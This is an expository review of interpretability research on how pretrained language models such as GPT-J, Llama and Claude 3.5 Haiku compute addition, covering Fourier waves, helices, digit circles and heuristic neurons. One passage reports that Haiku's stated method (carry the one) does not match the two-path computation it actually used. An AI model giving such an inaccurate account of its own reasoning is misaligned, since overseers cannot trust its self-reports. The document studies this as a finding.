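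Quirke and colleagues showed that the settled carry reaches the last layer and that the MLPs there use it. They did not find a head that identifies the column that a long carry chain depends on. In models for larger numbers, the carry signal becomes too faint for linear probes to trace back to its source. Quirke and colleagues suggest that these models compress the columns into a code based on place value, in which each additional digit narrows the gap between "carry" and "no carry".

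## How pretrained language models represent numbers when they add

Networks trained only on modular addition place numbers on circles, while small transformers that add digit by digit work column by column. Training on general text could lead to either method or to neither, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and sums are only a small part of text. Most research on this question uses models whose tokenizers give each number up to several hundred its own token, so the input isn't split into digit columns. Researchers have repeatedly found that these models also place numbers on circles, with periods that suit decimal numbers.

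### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. A typical question was "Put together 15 and 93." The model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly. To find out what each attention module and MLP contributed, the researchers used the model's output matrix to convert each one's output into logits for every possible answer.

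Some modules raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers. Plotted across the possible answers, the first pattern is a wave with a long period, and the second is a wave with a period of 2, 2.5, 5 or 10. Long-period waves have peaks too broad to separate 108 from 107, but the short-period waves can separate them. The five largest waves in the final logits add up to a peak at 108.

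Zhou and colleagues then removed the slow or the fast waves from the modules' outputs and measured accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly finds its remainders. The last column of the table shows that this division is not strict. Removing fast waves from the MLPs barely lowers accuracy if they remain in attention, but lowers it by another 51 points if they have already been removed there. The MLPs must therefore also supply remainders.

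The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same sums, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no fast waves and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it pretrained token embeddings and kept them fixed. GPT-J and Phi-2, which were pretrained but not fine-tuned on addition, had waves of similar periods when the prompt contained four worked examples.

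### The helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three pretrained models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J (six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before each sum, they put "Output ONLY a number." for GPT-J and Pythia, and "The following is a correct addition problem." for Llama. Accuracy was 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia and 98.0% for Llama. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

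After GPT-J's first layer, a Fourier transform of the residual stream for the numbers up to 360 has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The stream also has a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the angle gives a number's remainder and the height gives its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four circles that share one line. Their formula for the residual stream at the token for a is

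h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a matrix that linear regression fits separately at each layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement, and included 100 because that wave is large and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appears when they analyse 360 numbers but not 361, because a Fourier transform of odd length has no wave with a period of exactly 2.

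A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it with a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt a′+b and replaced the residual stream at a′ with the value that the formula gives for a. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a+b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each method:

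| Inserted value | a+b | a−23 | a×1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual residual stream for a | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

As a baseline, Kantamneni and Tegmark used the stream's principal components, the directions in which it varies most, taking as many of them as the helix has functions. For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the actual stream and clearly beat the baseline. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole stream at that token. But for multiplication by 1.5 and two other tasks, the principal components did better than the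 helix, so the stream also contains information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

### Adding 47 and 38 on four circles

On a circle of period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T. As in the Clock algorithm for modular addition, adding two numbers means adding their angles:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
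| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 and 185 |

The linear term rules out 185. This method has no separate step for the carry from 7+8, because the angle on the circle of period 100 already includes it.

The circle of period 100 barely separates the right answer, 85, from its neighbours, as with a single frequency in modular addition. If we score each candidate by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 306°, the angle for 85, both 84 and 86 get 0.998. If we add the scores from all four circles with equal weight, 85 gets 4, while 84 and 86 get 1.12. The highest-scoring wrong answers below 100 are 75 and 95, which get 3.81 because they differ from 85 only on the circle of period 100.

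GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the low answers came from missed carries, but these errors were no more common when the units digits carried. They think the errors arise when the model turns the helix into logits. The logits also tend to fall as the candidate numbers get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common.

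They also estimated how well a model could add with the line alone by fitting a line to GPT-J's number representations (R² = 0.997) and adding positions along it. For answers up to 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Even a little noise makes addition on a line inaccurate, which may be why models use circles.

### From two helices to one

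According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens, then calculates the sum in three stages. First, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn them into a helix for a+b. Finally, the MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into logits.

Patching supports this division. Of the 448 heads, 20 account for 84% of the effect of all the heads. Eleven of these 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b, five write the helix for a+b directly to the logits, and four do some of both. The MLPs matter more than the heads, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of the effect of all the MLPs. At the last token, the nine-function helix for a+b does better than 27 principal components at some layers.

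The researchers also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough for it to complete 80% of the prompts when all the others are fixed at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with fitted waves keeps about three-quarters of the performance. Before layer 19, the fitted waves depend mostly on a and b separately, and from layer 19 onwards mostly on a+b.

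Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs take in helices for a and b and produce one for a+b, but they could not isolate how the MLPs carry out this central step. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, although the Pizza algorithm would also produce the right angles from the same inputs. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where replacing the real residual stream at the last token with the helix for a+b works less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different MLPs may allow other methods, and that a model may use several methods at once. Other researchers instead explain the important neurons as a collection of heuristics.

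### A circle for each digit

The helix treats a number as one quantity. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) propose a separate circle for each decimal digit. The units circle is the same as the helix's circle of period 10. The tens circle resembles the helix's circle of period 100, except that numbers with the same tens digit, such as 40 to 49, share one point. On the helix's circle, each number is 3.6° further round than the last. The two angles never differ by more than 32.4°, so a probe for one will partly detect the other.

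Levy and Geva trained probes to read numbers up to 2,000 from the internal representations of Llama 3 8B and of Mistral 7B, which uses one token per digit. On numbers not used to train the probes, they got every decimal digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Accuracy was far lower in every other base tested, and a probe that mapped the whole number onto a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

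To test whether Llama uses these circles, they gave it sums such as "375+0=" and moved one digit of 375 to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit from 7 to 2, for example, should change the answer to 325. Llama gave the exact intended answer in only 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close one in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles affect the answer. But Llama must also represent the number in some other form or have copied it elsewhere before the intervention.

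In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for the same division in the MLPs. They selected neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, then copied those neurons' values from one sum into another. For example, copying the values of the units neurons from 261+512=773 into 347+231 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The groups of neurons are not fully separate, since swapping the units group also raised, by about 11 percentage points, the probability of an answer with both the tens and the units changed. The groups are also large, and on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them. The main experiments use only sums without carries, which are the easiest case for handling each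 column independently.

Carries seem to cause a distinct kind of error. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) separates wrong digits that are off by 1, which a missed or unnecessary carry would produce, from other wrong digits. The model's internal states for the off-by-one errors cluster near the boundary between neighbouring digits, while the states for other errors are scattered.

### Where the circles come from

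The periods hardly vary between models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Probes based on sine waves could also read numbers from sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, with more than 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models tested. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did much worse on these sentences.

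Different models might have similar number representations because they all learned the same useful structure, or because of a simple property of text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web text. The counts themselves have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because writers favour round numbers. The same peaks appear in transformers, LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) and classical word embeddings such as GloVe.

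Fu and colleagues, who include all the researchers behind the 2024 work on GPT-2-XL, therefore did not rely on a Fourier peak alone. They also tested whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding, and reported the result as κ, which is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters and an LSTM on the same ten billion tokens. For the last digit, κ was 85% for the transformer and near zero for the LSTM, although the LSTM's embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10.

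A one-dimensional example from their proof shows how this can happen. Let the embedding of n be

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

If A = 5 and B = 0.03, then 7, 17 and 27 are at 35, 35.03 and 35.06, and each last digit has its own stretch of the line. If B = 31 instead, they are at 35, 66 and 97, with numbers ending in other digits between them. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on A. But a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so with B = 31 it identifies the last digit of numbers below 1,000 about 11% of the time, barely above chance. Two models can therefore have the same Fourier spectrum while only one of them lets later layers extract the last digit with a linear step.

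Fu and colleagues changed the training text to find out what makes the digits readable. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, the peaks stayed but the probe did no better than chance. κ for the last digit fell from 85% to 29% when they moved sequences of numbers from one document to another, and to 45% when they prevented the model from seeing more than one number at a time. The model evidently learns about last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. The design of the network also matters, since giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised its κ from about zero to 39%.

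In models trained only on addition, whether circles appear depends on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each answer token is then the sum of two input tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, circles with these periods help with every token, and the probes for them were almost perfect. When every number and answer was below 1,000 and had a single token, no sum had to be reduced modulo 1,000. In that case, the frequencies varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. Zhou and colleagues also used single-token numbers, which explains why GPT-2-XL developed no fast waves when they trained it from scratch. The networks of Nanda and colleagues had single tokens too, but their task was itself modular.

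Which remainders are readable also depends on the base of the number system. With six-digit numbers in base 15, only the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 were readable, while none were readable in base 16. Fu and colleagues say this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor.

### Adding months in base 10

If Llama represents numbers on decimal circles, it might use them for questions that aren't written as sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months on a circle, so Llama could instead have moved six steps round a circle of period 12, as a network trained on addition modulo 12 might.

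They first searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that holds the result, so that swapping the values along these directions between two prompts should swap the answers. For months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, the result appeared at the last token around the MLP in layer 18. They then copied results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should make Llama answer "February", and this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly by itself. Copying the result of a month question into a plain addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March, so the model had not yet reduced them modulo 12.

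The patching also helps explain Llama's mistakes. For 63% of the month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patched prompt still produced the correct sum. In these cases, the error came from converting the sum (30 in this example) to a month.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to find the circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes' directions to change the angles on these circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, "four months after March" corresponds to 3 + 4 = 7, or July, and setting the circles to 6 should change the answer to June. Across all three tasks, these changes shifted the answers towards the intended targets.

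This is stronger evidence than a good fit on addition prompts. A probe trained on sums could succeed by finding directions that merely accompany the answer, such as those that prepare the model to output a particular digit. In a question about months, the model outputs a word, and the number 14 appears nowhere. If changing the decimal circles still produces the predicted month, later layers must be using the number the circles represent. The prediction could easily have failed, because the probes' training did not depend on months. The test still depended partly on the new tasks, because Feucht and colleagues used each task's own directions to choose which periods to change. They also had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so other features probably contribute to the answer.

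They traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum on that group's circle. Two of the neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model gives more probability to the numbers next to the correct answer, as the scores for 84 and 86 in the example would suggest.

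Llama could also use these neurons to perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values, both computed from the residual stream. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the first input and the other mainly from the second. Multiplying these values can produce terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which the angle-addition identities need. In plain sums, both values depend on both inputs, so the calculation is harder to separate.

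Decimal circles account for less of the calculation in at least one newer model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma4-12B-it in *Beyond the Readout*. Gemma is somewhat larger and uses one token per digit. In each model, they found the directions that control the answer to a sum and kept only the 11 that best matched Fourier waves. These recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Gemma computes at least part of the later digits before it writes the first, and holds them in some of its other directions. For pairs of answers with the same first digit, swapping these directions left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to the intended one in 77.6% of cases.

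## Whether pretrained models add by an algorithm or by many heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark explain addition in GPT-J as a single method, in which the model combines the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J and similar models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They argue that these models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each recognize one pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. A model that adds this way should fail wherever no rule fits well, whereas an algorithm for addition should work for any numbers the model can represent.

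### Finding the neurons behind the answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models without fine-tuning them, and report mainly on Llama 3 8B. Each prompt contains two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic arithmetic operators, with no instructions or worked examples. Every answer is a single token. Llama 3 8B answers 97% of the additions correctly.

To find the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP at a time, for example from a run on "21+17=" into a run on "226−68=". They then compared the probabilities of the two answers, r = 158 and r′ = 38, before the replacement (P) and after it (P*):

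E = ½ · [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

If the replacement doubles the probability of 38 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect E is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

Only six attention heads matter much for addition. Three of them work for all four operators. One copies the first number to "=", another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The first MLP adds information to each number's token, such as whether the number is above 100 or ends in 8. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer at "=", and layer 16 is the first layer where a linear probe can read it.

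The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value. Faithfulness is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, then rescaled, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. A circuit that gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20 would score 0.95 before rescaling, even though it answers wrongly.

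Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the later MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. When they plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt, they saw five recurring types of pattern:

| Type | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | the result is between 150 and 180 |
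| Modulo | the first number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | the tens digit of the result is 5 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal |
| Multiple results (division only) | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program assigned these patterns to neurons. For a pattern that k prompts match, the program takes the k prompts that activate the neuron most strongly and assigns the pattern if at least 60% of them match it. For patterns in the result, it also takes into account how much the neuron's output raises the logit of the correct answer. The program found at least one pattern for 91% of the neurons. The 60% threshold is strict for rare patterns but not for common ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on parity would reach about 50% on that pattern.

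### How weak rules can pick out one answer

One neuron in the last layer of Llama 3 8B raises the logits of the numbers from 250 to 259. Its labels include a result between 240 and 270 and a result with 5 as its tens digit. A neuron in layer 17 has labels for a first number and a second number that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5. The sum 122+132 matches all these patterns. Two numbers that leave remainder 2 have a sum that leaves remainder 4, and because 122 and 132 are both even, their sum is even too. If each of these four rules adds one point to every answer that fits it, a simplification, the scores are:

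| Rule | 254 | 259 | 252 | 264 | 354 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 240 and 270 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No single rule identifies 254, but it is the only number that fits all four. Removing any one rule would leave 254 tied with at least one wrong answer. The real model has thousands of these neurons with overlapping patterns, so the right answer can often still score highest when some are missing.

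The ablations support this. For each pattern, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered prompts that match it and 100 that don't, then set all the neurons labelled with that pattern to zero. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and fell less on the others. In a second experiment, they removed, for each prompt, neurons whose labels matched its numbers and answer. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not match.

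In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the prompts the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average. The researchers had expected the model to fail when too few rules matched a prompt. The matching neurons on the incorrectly answered prompts gave the correct answer slightly less total support, so the failures seem to come from weak or unreliable rules rather than missing ones.

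Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their labels until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. But the first checkpoint they tested was already fairly good at arithmetic, so they did not observe the beginning of learning. Gradual growth is also compatible with an algorithm, because the Fourier circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network formed gradually too.

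### Two paths in a larger model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) reports a more organized combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model included here only for comparison because it is not small. The researchers approximated the model's MLPs with a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced how the features influence one another and the output.

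To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. There, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

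The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. The correct answer is then the number closest to the estimate that ends in the right digit, such as 95 when the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5. A model with both the estimate and the last digit therefore doesn't need a separate signal for the carry. This bears on *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which questions whether the known circuits for addition are faithful, given that carrying is an essential part of the algorithm.

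When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But their analysis showed that it had produced this answer using the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learns each skill. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its circuits for addition form during training without any such description. Its explanation is not entirely wrong, since the model does seem to have memorized that 6+9 ends in 5.

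The 6+9 feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can predict the cited volume's year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before. When the researchers replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

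### Last-digit neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of features in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the output. For each digit from 0 to 9, they then measured how well a neuron's contribution separates sums ending in that digit from all others. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and scores of 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation.

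For each possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or higher. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, and its average contribution was 60 times as large for those sums as for other sums. Many neurons also separated sums by their tens digit, but less cleanly. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum.

As a check, they searched for neurons that respond to the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one strong neuron for 2 and one for 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, all scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

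The replication therefore found neurons in a small model that match both of Haiku's paths. It did not trace how the size neurons and the last-digit neurons combine, and for addition it estimated the neurons' contributions but did not ablate them.

### Digits, words and code

If the heuristic neurons respond only to sums written in symbols, they are a small part of how a model does arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether they do in three Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The researchers wrote the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. For each operator and format, they used 100 correctly answered prompts to find the most important neurons and another 100 to test them. All the neurons came from the later layers, at the last token of the prompt.

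In the eight-billion-parameter model, the overlap between formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance, and removing them quickly destroyed it. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also compared the neurons' labels. Among the shared addition neurons, 53.9% had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. The share was lower for the other operators and averaged 30.6% across all four. Most neurons, however, kept at least some of their labels.

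They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying random neurons' values corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the model fails when it doesn't activate that circuit properly. The experiment supports the shared circuit better than it supports this explanation of the failures, because by the later layers these neurons already carry information about the answer. Copying their values may therefore give the failed run an answer that it never computed.

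de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked a related question about number words. They gave 13 pretrained models, ten of them with no more than nine billion parameters, 2,000 problems with two or three numbers to add or subtract. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's own answers, right or wrong.

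| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

The overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. The correlations are across the 13 models, and the one for Italian is not statistically significant.

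The circuits also helped predict which problems a model would solve. In English, 12 of the 13 models used the digit circuit significantly more when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. A model that hardly used the circuit almost always failed, but one that used it could still fail for other reasons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuit use predicted success in English about as well as the model's uncertainty about its next token did, but in Spanish and Italian uncertainty was the better predictor.

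De Varda and colleagues found small overlaps, but Naganna and colleagues found a shared core that was nearly sufficient. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Naganna and colleagues identified neurons only from problems the model had solved, whereas de Varda and colleagues included many failures. Only the second approach would show failures that occur because the model never activates its usual circuit. Neither study settles whether the shared neurons implement an algorithm, because a model could also reuse a set of heuristics. De Varda and colleagues say that their method cannot identify the computation.

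### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron can be part of a trigonometric method and still look like a heuristic. Suppose its input depends on the sum s = a+b as a wave of period 10:

input = cos(2π(s−5)/10) − 0.85.

If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's input is 0.15. If it ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is about 0.81, so the input is negative, and for other last digits it is lower still. After a ReLU, the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit waves to the neurons' inputs, so they would be right to describe this neuron as periodic. Nikankin and colleagues label the activity after the nonlinear function, so they would also be right to describe it as a digit-pattern heuristic.

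Range heuristics can arise in the same way. A ReLU neuron with input cos(2π(s−85)/100) − 0.95 is active only for sums s from 80 to 90 and from 180 to 190. Many models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which would make the cut-off less sharp.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what "heuristic" means. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a heuristic based on which inputs activate it and which answers it favours. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines heuristics from the structure of the task, without reference to neurons, and allows that a model may combine them with exact computation.

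A label such as "the result ends in 5" describes what a neuron responds to, but doesn't explain how the neuron gets that information about a+b. A neuron can detect that the sum falls in some range by adding the sizes of the two numbers, if the residual stream stores them along suitable directions. Detecting the last digit of the sum is harder. Because cos(2π(a+b)/10) is not a function of a plus a function of b, either the neuron itself or an earlier one must combine the two numbers nonlinearly. The trigonometric account is an attempt to explain this step.

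In the Llama models, the two accounts may describe successive stages. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that place the sum on decimal circles. The last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are all in layers 19 to 31. In Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues could read the correct answer with a linear probe more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, in all three formats. When they labelled the shared addition neurons on plain sums, 79% of the labels described the result rather than the two numbers being added.

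On this reading, a small group of neurons computes the sum on circles, and a much larger group turns it into an answer. Most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics would belong to the larger group. The evidence comes from slightly different versions of Llama, and nobody has fully shown how the 28 neurons add plain numbers. The change that Kantamneni and Tegmark found around layer 19 of GPT-J also fits this reading.

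### Predictions that could separate the accounts

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes the field as having no consensus and considers a mixture of reasoning and memorized heuristics likely. The two accounts still make different predictions, and researchers have tested some of them:

| Observation | Separate heuristics | Trigonometric method | Tested in small pretrained models? |
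|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | occur where the matching rules are weak | lie at distances that the circles barely distinguish | yes, but not decisively |
| Removing one type of neuron | harms the sums that match its pattern | removing a whole period harms sums of every kind | the first yes, the second only in part |
| 36+59 and 37+58 | can activate different last-digit neurons | activate the same neurons once the model has computed the sum | no |
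| Remainders that neurons detect | could include any useful divisor | match the periods of the circles | yes, for the sum |
| Unfamiliar ranges of numbers | accuracy drops where the rules end | accuracy holds if the same circles represent the numbers | not cleanly |

GPT-J's wrong answers are most often off by exactly 10, as the helix account predicts. But a model with reliable rules for the last digit and poor rules for size would make the same mistakes, and so would Haiku, with its two paths, if its size estimate were too far off. Knowing which sums a model gets wrong would be more informative. Nikankin and colleagues found only a slight difference between those sums and others in how strongly the neurons they identified supported the correct answer.

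Their ablations by pattern have a similar limitation. On a circle of period 10, some neurons respond most to sums ending in 5 and others to sums ending in 6. Removing the first group would harm sums ending in 5 the most, whichever account is right. A better test would remove all the neurons of one period together. Feucht and colleagues came close when they removed the two neurons for odd and even sums. But removing a parity rule from a bag of heuristics could also make the numbers next to the correct answer more likely, so larger periods would be a stronger test.

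The sums 36+59 and 37+58 are both 95, but one requires adding 6+9 and the other 7+8. A lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair, while a neuron that reads the angle of the sum should respond equally to both. Haiku has a feature for 6+9, which is evidence for a lookup table. However, the method that found it allows only a few features to be active at a time, so it may split a smooth circle into pieces. Arora and colleagues searched Llama only for properties of the sum, so their replication does not test this prediction.

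The search for remainders gives clearer evidence against a bag of arbitrary rules. Nikankin and colleagues' list of heuristics, which covers all four operators, includes remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13. For the sum in addition, Arora and colleagues found strong neurons only for the divisors 2, 5 and 10, which are also periods of the helix. This finding is compatible with rules about decimal digits, because the last digit alone determines the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

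The prediction about unfamiliar numbers matters most in practice. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets Feucht and colleagues' work as discovering a general addition algorithm. It therefore predicts that Llama 3.1 8B will handle unseen examples as long as the same circuit controls the output. This prediction is hard to test in a pretrained model, because small sums are common in text and researchers usually can't tell which ones the model has seen.

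GPT-J answered 80.5% of sums correctly when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added an instruction to the prompt, but only 23% when Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without an instruction. Since the tests differed in both range and prompt, either could have caused the drop. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the main direction in GPT-J's number representations jumps at 100, so a method that works for two-digit numbers may not work for three-digit numbers.

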